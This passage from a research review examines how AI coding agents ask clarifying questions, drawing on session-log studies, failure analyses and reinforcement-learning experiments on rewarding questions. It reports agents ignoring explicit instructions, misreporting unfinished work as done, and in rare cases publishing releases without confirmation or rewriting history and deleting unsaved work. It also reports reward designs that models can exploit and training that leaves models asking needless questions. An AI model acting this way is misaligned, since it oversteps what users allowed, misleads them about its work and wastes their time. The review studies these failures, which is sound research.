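| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
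| To get missing credentials or access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about a vague or incomplete request. Some of the choices between approaches would also count as clarifying questions, such as asking the manager whether to export the filtered rows or the whole dataset. But a request for a password or a test result does not show that the agent noticed a gap in the requirements. Users most often interrupted to supply something the agent lacked or correct something it had got wrong. The agent might have obtained some of that information by asking at the right time.

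Anthropic interprets Claude stopping to ask more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Complex tasks also tend to involve more steps, so Claude may simply have more chances to stop during a turn. The increase can't show that asking comes with general capability, because Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

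People's habits changed with experience too. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in rather than routinely approve each action. An agent that fails to ask may therefore do less harm with an experienced user who is watching than with someone who has left it to run.

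### Fewer questions in a public dataset

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *SWE-chat*, using data that other researchers can inspect. They collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that records a coding agent's sessions and links them to the resulting code. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls (such as reading a file). It also records whether the agent or a person wrote each line of the saved code. Claude Code produced about 69% of the sessions.

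Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Baumann and colleagues remark that the rate of agent stops is much lower than the rate Anthropic reported. Users also interrupted more often than Claude asked, the reverse of Anthropic's finding.

The rates differ partly because the 3% is an average over all turns, whereas the 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks. If the rate on those tasks is more than twice the rate on the simplest ones, the rate on the simplest must be below 8.2%, so Anthropic's overall average could be much closer to 3% than the 16.4% figure suggests. Turns in SWE-chat were also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with 45, which left less time in each turn for the user or the agent to stop the work.

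The two studies may also count different things as questions. Baumann and colleagues' example of an agent stopping to ask is a call to AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's built-in tool for questions. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions that Claude asked at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended, which would catch those questions but also include requests for access or approval. The difference in counting could explain the reversed order, but so could differences between the users. SWE-chat covers early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Anthropic's sample is far broader, but outsiders can't check its classifications.

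SWE-chat also records what users did after a turn ended. A language model classified about 46% of prompts as pushback, where the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Including interruptions brings the figure to 50.2%. This overstates how often agents failed, because a "correction" includes supplying information that the user had not given before. If the manager sees a working CSV export and writes "finance needs Excel", that could count as pushback even though the agent did what the original request said.

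Interruptions were unusually common just after the agent had finished a plan. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent proposes what it will do before it edits any files. Leaving that mode accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users apparently read the plan, saw an assumption they disliked and redirected the agent while changing course still took little work. This is good evidence for stating assumptions early, at least with users who read them.

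Of the code that agents produced, 59% reached the saved version of the project. Users deleted most of the rest. Developers sometimes try an idea and drop it, so not every deletion reflects a misunderstanding. But the dataset tends to miss the worst failures, because a user who abandons the agent's work may never save the session. A language model rated the success of the sessions, and the average score was 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 51 if abandoned sessions missing from the dataset made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero.

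### Who decides what

People leave much unspecified on purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

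Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the export example, the manager would normally decide who may export and leave the choice of code library to the agent. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made matter most here, because some of them are about what the user wants. The study can't separate the decisions that users knowingly delegated from the ones they overlooked.

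A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per turn. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Agents therefore did the most work between check-ins when they had decided most about the goal, so a wrong guess in those sessions could affect more work before the user had a chance to correct it.

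Users who knew the subject got more from each prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript, partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they told Claude to verify. A typical prompt led to five actions when it came from a novice and 12 when it came from an expert. Claude counted a session as a verified success if it judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, and everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

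These comparisons hold the type of work and its estimated value constant, so experts did not do better just by choosing different jobs. But the expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. The results are consistent with the idea that precise requests help, but they do not separate precision from the other things experts do, such as catching mistakes. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a user apparently needs only a working knowledge of the subject to steer the agent.

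### Misread requests and ignored instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects to find out what agents did wrong, which rates of pushback don't show. About 5,800 sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which a developer's pushback revealed a failure. A second pass discarded nearly half of these because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be real failures.

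The table gives the percentage of episodes with each kind of failure. An episode can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Failure | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
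| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

In about 44% of the misread requests, the developer had left out an important detail and the agent filled it in with a plausible guess. One agent interpreted "pagination" as a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages with explicit navigation. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes (44% of the 27% that involved a misread request). Across all kinds of failure, an underspecified instruction was a cause in 15% of episodes.

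Ignored instructions were more common. In 74% of the episodes where an agent broke an explicit instruction, the researchers' judge model found that the agent had clearly received the instruction but did not follow it. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the agent already had the information.

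The comparison probably understates the role of gaps. A developer who wrote "don't touch the database" will notice and complain if the agent touches it. But if the manager never thought about who may export, nobody may notice the missing rule until customer data leaks, long after the log ends. Developers may also fix small misunderstandings themselves. The analysis behind *SWE-Touch*, Tan and colleagues' benchmark of user edits, found that users changed code themselves in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Those edits may not have been corrections, but a count of complaints in the chat would leave out any that were.

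Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of failure episodes only wasted time and reduced trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. These percentages combine all kinds of failure, but the figures for faulty code allow a rough estimate for the others. A quarter of the faulty-code episodes damaged the system, and these account for about 718 of the 1,372 damaging episodes. This implies that about 5% of the episodes without faulty code, which include most of the misread requests and ignored instructions, caused damage.

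In most of the rare severe cases, agents ignored limits on what they were allowed to do. They published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. When an agent misread a request, it appears from the logs that the developer usually just had to explain it and have the agent try again. The judge model matched the experts' severity ratings in only 64% of a sample, so all these severity estimates are approximate. But they are consistent with Anthropic's autonomy study, which estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API were irreversible.

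Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended only after the developer pushed back. This is little evidence about whether agents can correct themselves, because the researchers found episodes by looking for pushback. An agent that corrected a mistake before the developer complained would seldom appear in the data.

They also found failures much less often than SWE-chat found pushback. They counted about 0.05 failure episodes per turn in command-line sessions and 0.13 in code editors, while SWE-chat recorded pushback after nearly half of its prompts. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap, since one episode can take several complaints to settle and the researchers kept only well-supported cases. Even so, the gap suggests that much of what SWE-chat counts as pushback is ordinary steering.

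### Requirements after the first edit

Some of that steering consists of new requirements, and Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured their effect. Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) describes the study in detail. The researchers began with 3,553 SWE-chat sessions whose edits they could replay one by one, so they knew what the agent had written when each requirement arrived. Two language models searched the conversations for requirements that appeared after the first edit. The researchers then compared each arrival with up to three other points in the same session where a similar amount of code was in place but no requirement had arrived.

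Over the five edits that followed a new requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their earlier work, compared with 29.4 after the comparison points (ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three-quarters of the lost lines had already survived at least three edits, so most of the rework was to settled code rather than to code the agents had just written.

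Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026) reports that only 402 of the 3,553 sessions had usable arrivals, so the evidence is limited, and the main comparison rests on 452 arrivals. A stricter way of matching the comparison points lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Deleted lines are also a crude measure, because moving or reformatting code can look like deletion, and some deletion is useful. The programs in SlopCodeBench deteriorated partly because agents added to old code that they should have reorganized.

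Late requirements rarely reversed earlier ones. Of the late requirements, 49% narrowed what the agent could do, 32% added something, 9.5% replaced an earlier requirement, and 9.2% removed one. In a separate classification, 10.7% contradicted what the user had said before.

It is harder to say whether a question at the start would have uncovered these late requirements. The researchers attributed 82% of them to the user's preferences, 16% to seeing what the agent had built and 2% to outside events. Vaughan concludes that users could almost always have stated these preferences earlier. Pipeline Mag, quoting the paper's abstract, concludes instead that people discover what they want by looking at the result. The 16% figure favours Vaughan's reading, but labelling a requirement a preference doesn't establish that the user had it in mind at the start. The manager, for example, may always have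 preferred Excel to CSV but thought of it only on opening the file. The log would contain the same message whether or not the manager had thought of it earlier. The two models that labelled the triggers also agreed less well on them than on the type of change.

Late requirements appeared in 18% to 22% of the sessions that started from a clean state, far below the 87.6% of harvested tasks that draw on later messages. The two figures are not directly comparable because Jiang and colleagues counted only new requirements after the first edit, whereas a harvested task can draw on a later message that clarifies an earlier request or arrives before any code exists. Many SWE-chat sessions also involve little new code, since users often want an explanation or help with saving their work.

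### Two experiments on late requirements

Jiang and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out whether learning of a requirement late causes agents to redo work. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Aider, an open-source coding harness, on 25 tasks with two rounds of work each. In the first experiment, the agent learned of a constraint either at the start or in the second round. Agents that learned of it late rewrote 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for agents that had known from the start.

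That difference is close to inevitable, because an agent given the constraint at the start has almost nothing left to change in the second round. The total over both rounds is a fairer measure, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 4.4 lines lower when the constraint came late. Final code passed 95.0% of the tests with early disclosure and 92.9% with late disclosure. Late disclosure therefore mostly moved work to the second round and did little harm to the result. However, the tasks were small and the agents nearly always succeeded, so there was little room for a loss to show.

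In the second experiment, both groups received the same change in the second round, but only one was warned in the first round that a constraint was coming. The warning made a difference of only 0.16 lines, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.06, and correctness was 92.7% in one group and 93.8% in the other. Jiang and colleagues caution that finding no effect does not prove there is none. The result is unsurprising, though, because a warning that something will change, without a hint of what, gives an agent nothing to prepare for. If the manager had said that the file format might change, the agent could have kept the code that writes the file separate from the rest. The experiment did not test a warning that specific, or whether the agent would have done better by asking.

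### Where logs and experiments agree

The logs support the experiments on several points. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 often failed to implement requirements it knew about, and ignoring instructions was the most common failure in Tang and colleagues' sessions. In both, agents also reported unfinished work as done. The nearly unchanged correctness in Jiang and colleagues' experiments resembles the FeatureLoop results in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, where agents implemented newly requested behaviour on the first response in 77.3% of cases.

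Outright changes of mind are less common in real sessions than experiments might suggest. They account for 5% of interruptions in Anthropic's data and about a tenth of late requirements in Jiang and colleagues'. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. Most users kept the same goal and added detail. Tests like FeatureLoop, in which requests build on one another, therefore resemble ordinary use more than tests that divide their cases evenly among additions, revisions and retractions. A withdrawn requirement may still cause serious problems.

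The findings differ most on how readily agents ask questions. Anthropic describes an agent that consults its users more as tasks get harder, while in HiL-Dynamics Claude Code and Codex hardly asked anything under their default instructions. SWE-chat's rate of 3% per turn seems closer to the experimental results, but it doesn't prove that agents ask too little, because many turns leave nothing to ask about. For example, an agent told to save its work to the project's repository rarely needs clarification. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, every task lacks several pieces of information that only the user can provide.

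The two kinds of evidence are also compatible, because an agent can ask more often on difficult tasks, as Anthropic found, and still miss most of the gaps in them. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked far more often about shortened bug reports than about complete ones, so some Claude models do respond to missing information. Anthropic's data can't show how many gaps the agent missed, because nobody marked the gaps in those 500,000 sessions.

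Researchers could make a partial estimate of blocker recall in real work from the rules that users volunteer after the agent has written the code, since the agent did not obtain those rules by asking. Developers would judge which of them a question at the start would have revealed. Researchers would also need to count needless questions, since agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions ignored some requests to stop asking for confirmation.

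## Experiments that train models to ask

In HiL-Dynamics, better instructions helped Codex a great deal, but it still performed well below agents with full information. Other researchers have instead trained models on tasks with missing information. Most take complete tasks, hide part of each one, let the model question a simulated user that has the hidden part, and train the model by reinforcement learning.

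*IntentRL* (2026), a typical example, trains a model to question users before a long research job. It makes detailed research requests vaguer and treats the removed details as the user's unstated intent. The model first learns from dialogues prepared in advance, then practises with a simulated user that reacts to its questions.

The recipe doesn't specify what to reward. Suppose the manager's export ticket is missing its row limit and permission rule. A researcher could reward each question that recovers one of them, a finished export that passes its tests, or both. If only a passing export is rewarded, the model may ask a good question about permissions, make a mistake in the file writer, and receive no credit for the question. The model also has to finish the whole job before it gets any feedback. Rewarding questions gives feedback sooner and with less computation, but the model can then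 earn a reward without doing the job well.

### Why rewarding questions invites too many

If a useful question earns a point and a useless one carries no penalty, the model maximizes its expected reward by asking questions for as long as it can, because even a question with a 5% chance of being useful has a positive expected reward.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used nearly this reward in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on professional writing tasks such as preparing a lesson plan. They gave the model the goal and the facts of each task but withheld the recommended procedure and the required contents. The model could ask up to five questions. Each question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user's answer drew on at least one withheld sentence, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge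 model graded it against a checklist.

Training raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.65. But one of the trained model's questions about a maths lesson plan was how to create a flexible plan that adapts to pupils' engagement. A teacher who wants help with a plan would expect the assistant to work that out. The simulated user could answer because it had the recommended procedure, so a question like this could earn the full reward. Three human annotators preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 62% of comparisons, and o3-mini's in 20%. However, Huang and colleagues had told them to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, and such questions aren't necessarily easy for a user to answer.

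Rewarding a model only for its questions does not always make it ask too many. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model to handle bookings such as hotels and restaurants. A judge model scored each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and specificity, and the model received no reward for completing the booking. Its success rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The researchers had removed redundant questions from the training dialogues, which may have helped. They warn that their reward does not penalize needless questions and that a model could exploit this in other settings.

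Researchers can also correct a reward during training. *EAU* (2026) describes a system that revises hand-made intermediate rewards when they lead the agent away from its final objective.

### HiL-Bench's training run

Elfeki and colleagues made bad questions costly. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 of HiL-Bench's database tasks and tested it on the other 30, then did the same separately with the software tasks. The reward for each attempt was

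0.3 × (questions that hit a new blocker) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (blockers found) / (blockers in the task)

Agents earned no extra reward for solving the task. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks five questions and finds two blockers scores 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds all four scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 1, or −2.4, which is worse than the zero it would get for asking no questions.

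The reward still favours asking when in doubt. In a task with four blockers, finding another adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a question that finds none subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. Like Ask-F1, the reward does not depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

In a blog post about *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the software tasks. The share of tasks solved also rose, though neither the post nor the text of the paper gives the size of the increase. Some increase was likely, because an agent can't pass a HiL-Bench task without resolving every blocker.

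Training a model only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. Elfeki and colleagues call this their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

Thirty tasks are too few to measure such gains precisely. They contain about 120 blockers on the database side and 107 on the software side. If an agent's success on each blocker were independent of the others, chance alone could produce a difference of about 13 points between two runs with recall near 50%. If an agent tended to find either all the blockers in a task or none, the margin would be about 25 points. The database gain of 28 points exceeds both margins, but the software gain of 17 exceeds only the first. These margins are rough because Ask-F1 also depends on precision, and because testing on the same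 tasks before and after training removes some of the noise. The evidence for transfer is weaker because those gains were smaller, although it helps that they appeared in both directions. The share of tasks solved is even less certain because each task counts for 3.3 points.

Even if the transfer is real, the model may simply have learned that ask_human is worth using and that it works only with narrow questions. That would help in both domains, because they share a harness, the ask_human tool and a simulated user that rejects broad questions, and every task in both has several gaps. Adding tasks with no missing information would help show whether the model recognizes gaps or asks out of habit, since only a model with the habit would ask questions on them.

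### Learning which questions matter

A question about a real gap in a request can still be a poor one if the answer would hardly affect the work or the user can't supply it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), two of whom also worked on Ambig-SWE, measured both problems and then trained a model to avoid them. Their model, CLARITI, is a version of Qwen3 8B that writes questions about a bug report before a separate coding agent starts work.

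To find out which information matters, they removed different kinds of detail from issues in SWE-bench Verified and ran a coding agent on 700 of the altered versions. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each kind of detail contributed to success. Information about the error itself, such as an error message, had the highest weight at 0.34, followed by details of how to implement the fix at 0.18. Links and other outside references had the lowest, at 0.07. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

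The paper argues that the details people leave out most often are not the most useful ones, but it reports the figures inconsistently. The text gives expected behaviour as the most commonly missing category, absent from 65% of badly underspecified issues, while a table gives that figure for error information. If the table is correct, users most often leave out the information the agent most needs.

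To find out what users can answer, the researchers compared questions from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano with the complete issues. They counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the record of where a program failed), while unanswerable ones were often about the software's internal workings. The complete issue is an imperfect guide to what users know, since they may know more than they wrote.

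The reward for a set of questions combines these findings:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + important)

"New" is the share of questions that the shortened issue does not answer, "specific" is the share that are neither generic nor repetitive, and "answerable" is the share that the complete issue answers. "Important" is the average weight of the details requested. A set of questions that fails one stage scores zero and does not go on to the next. Because these are all shares or averages, adding a question raises the reward only if it improves the set. HiL-Bench's reward, by contrast, grows with each new blocker found.

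The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of questions | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the "answerable" reward | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the "important" reward | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
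| Complete issue, no questions | 41.6 | – |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing information. On an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked about software versions and configuration, and whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing.

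Only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the complete issue. CLARITI's advantage came mostly from what it asked about. The error was the subject of 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Training taught CLARITI, the smaller model, which questions tend to be useful, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that GPT-5 was better at finding gaps when doing so required a deep understanding of the code.

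### Why imitation may fail

A developer could also train a model to imitate good dialogues. In the lesson-plan study, this lowered Qwen's score from 0.50 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47.

The examples may be at fault, because the model that wrote them had seen the whole task, including the hidden parts. If it knew that exports must stop at 50,000 rows, it would have the agent ask about a row limit. A model that imitates this learns to ask about row limits without learning how to tell that one is missing, and its next task may have a different gap. CLARITI's training data avoided part of this problem because the researchers removed example questions that mentioned things found only in the complete issue. Imitation still raised success by less than two points, so the example writer's knowledge of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

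Imitation also rewards the model for resembling the example, whether or not the question in it made any difference. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, first trained Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 example dialogues. The model then gave better answers but never asked a question in the main test. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own questions and reinforces those that earn a reward.

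Imitation sometimes works, however. In *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it raised a small model's score on a travel-planning test from 26.7% to 50.5%. Bad examples may also help. In the SpeakRL experiment, simple imitation reached only 28.8%. Training on pairs of dialogues, where the agent asked and succeeded in one and didn't ask and failed in the other, reached 45.7%, almost the same as the 46.2% from reinforcement learning. This suggests that a model needs examples of failing by not asking, as well as examples of asking well.

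### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

AskBench, CIGAsk and CLEAT, three methods from 2026, differ in how they score the questions a model asks. For AskBench, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026, *When and What to Ask*) removed details from exam-style questions in fields such as medicine and mathematics, and kept a checklist of what they had removed. The reward depends on how many checklist items the model's latest question covers.

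| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about no missing item | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some missing items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about every missing item | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. Not all of this gain came from better asking, because the model also improved on complete questions. For example, its accuracy on one set of complete medical questions rose from 65% to 94%. Among cases where the model gave a final answer, the share in which it had obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%, which is better evidence that its asking improved.

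The trained model also asked when it had no need to. On a separate set of instructions, the untrained model responded directly to every clear one. The trained model did so 62.5% of the time, and a version trained to correct users' false claims did so 50% of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of one-eighth, so the test may have included only eight clear instructions. Still, the training makes this behaviour likely, because the reward deducts two points for answering before the last turn, even if the model already has everything it needs, and the training requests all had missing details or false claims. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can adjust to suit the cost of interaction.

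### Rewarding information that leads to the answer

A checklist takes work to prepare for every task. For CIGAsk, Li and colleagues instead measured whether the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. They used a copy of the model that stayed fixed during training and calculated

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.6 with it. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers multiply this by 0.3, so the question earns 0.33. The copy must stay fixed, or the measure would shift as the model learned. When they let the model in training score its own questions, it asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous queries.

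Information gain can't reward a question that the model never asks, so CIGAsk also scores the model's decision whether to ask. When a query is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. When the query is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and scores 0 for answering directly. The final answer also gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words match the correct answer.

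The main test used questions about financial tables. One was about a company's operating loss carryforward but didn't specify the year. The untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing useful and gave a wrong answer, while the CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed.

| Training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries (%) | Asked about clear queries (%) |
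|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Answer reward and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The bonus mainly affected how often the model asked, and information gain made its questions more useful. But only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Among 100 typical queries, the full model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Most of its questions would therefore be unnecessary. Each result also comes from a single training run.

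### Rewarding the difference a question makes

An answer can tell an agent something about the user without helping it do the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Knowing the user's favourite airline wouldn't help the agent choose, but knowing their arrival deadline would.

Their method, CLEAT, estimates the value of a question by trying the task both ways. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the model continues several times after asking the question and several times without being made to ask it:

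value of asking = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

If the export agent succeeds in three of four runs after asking about permissions and in one of four when it proceeds without asking, the question is worth 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. This is a practical version of the ask-or-guess rule because it doesn't require separate estimates of p and R. It also reflects how well the agent uses answers. Asking for a file's name is worth little if the agent then searches the code for the file anyway, as Qwen 3 Coder often did in Ambig-SWE.

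A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict the value of each candidate question. When the agent is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is positive. The researchers update the controller throughout training because a question's value changes as the agent improves.

With Qwen3 4B, CLEAT had the highest score in all ten test settings, averaged over three training runs. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for imitation, the next best method. Some of its other leads were very small. On telecom support tasks it scored 24.9% and training on the final result alone scored 24.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without the controller, the model kept most of its gain on travel planning, scoring 59.5%, so the training had changed the model itself.

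The researchers also replaced the controller's predictions during training with a measure of how much an answer would reveal about the user's goal. Results were worse in all six settings, and in two they were worse than with no guidance. This supports rewarding a question for its effect on the task. But CLEAT needs repeated runs from the same moment with the same user goal, which is easy to arrange with a simulated user but very hard with a real one.

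### What training small models can show

These experiments show that training can teach small models to ask better questions. Several groups found this with different rewards and kinds of task, so the result doesn't depend on HiL-Bench's 30 test tasks. Most of them compared the trained model with the same model before training, so the gains didn't come from starting with a stronger model. The closest comparison for CLARITI is the same model trained only by imitation, which did much worse.

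These experiments also help separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the reward. In CLEAT's comparisons, a model trained on incomplete tasks with a user to ask, but rewarded only for the final result, improved from 26.7% to 42.3% on travel planning. On AskBench's questions with missing details, the same training raised accuracy by only about one point. In CIGAsk, a model rewarded only for its answer still asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries. Incomplete tasks and a user to ask can therefore be enough in some settings, but often the model also needs a reward for asking.

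These experiments do not show that larger models need the same training. The largest model that improved through reinforcement learning has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. In the lesson-plan study, Huang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. They used questions from real meetings rather than reinforcement learning, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.57. CLEAT outperformed training on the final result alone at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but all three sizes are small by current standards. CLARITI matched GPT-5, but GPT-5 had only a prompt, and HiL-Dynamics shows how much a strong model's behaviour can depend on its prompt. A fairer test would train a leading model to ask and compare it with the same model without that training, given the best available instructions. The model's initial performance would also be hard to interpret,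 because leading models may already have had such training, as Anthropic says Claude has.

The gains might also shrink with real users, who are often less cooperative than simulated ones. In Huang and colleagues' lesson-plan study, people rated the model's questions but did not have to answer them.

### Training for changed requests

All these methods treat the user's goal as fixed and partly hidden. Their rewards train a model to find out what the manager wants, but not to replace a CSV writer when the manager later decides on Excel. Huang and colleagues say that CLEAT's effectiveness with evolving goals has not yet been established, and the lesson-plan study by Huang and colleagues leaves such goals to future work. Zou and colleagues use InterruptBench to test agents on changed requests, not to train them to revise their work.

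Training agents to handle revised requirements appears to be much rarer. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) describes simulated dialogues in which the user's intention changes after the agent first reports back. The user usually still wants the same thing, such as a chair, but adds new requirements. The agent's best response is to set a new reminder and keep watching for a match, so it has little finished work to undo.

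*LiveAsset* (2026) presents a system that learns from users' corrections. The system compares the original result with the revised one, infers what the user wanted, and stores this with requirements that the agent can check in similar tasks later. An agent that had once switched the manager's export from CSV to Excel could start with Excel the next time. This might reduce the need for revisions, but it would not directly teach the agent to make them.

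The tests described earlier could be a starting point for such training. SWE-Shift already saves an agent's work partway through a task and resumes it with a changed request. A training run could do the same many times and reward the attempts that pass. The reward would have to cover the requirements that still apply as well as the new one, or the model could learn to satisfy the latest message by breaking earlier work. The reward would also need more lenient checks than some of SWE-Shift's.

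## Whether more capable models do better

The training experiments don't show whether leading models learn to ask without such training as they become more capable. The best evidence is the public HiL-Bench leaderboard, to which Elfeki and colleagues have added new models since their paper appeared in April 2026. In the paper, the best model solved about a quarter of the tasks. By December 2026, the leaderboard had 41 entries, and the top two, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, solved 79.7% and 77.3%.

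The leaderboard's main score is pass@3. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.3% fits the 5% of database tasks and 3% of software tasks it solved in the paper, whereas its Ask-F1 averaged about 27%. Nearly every entry ran in SWE-agent with the same tools and step limit. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it needs something it can't find in the project.

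### Scores by family

The table covers the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The month is when the model came out or, if that date is unavailable, a month by which it was already in use. The margins of error are at the 95% confidence level.

| Model | Out by (2026) | Tasks solved (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | April | 38.3 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 41.7 | 5.7 |
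| Opus 4.8 | June | 35.3 | 5.6 |
| Fable 5 | June | 56.3 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5 | September | 57.0 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 77.3 | 4.4 |
| **GPT** | | | |
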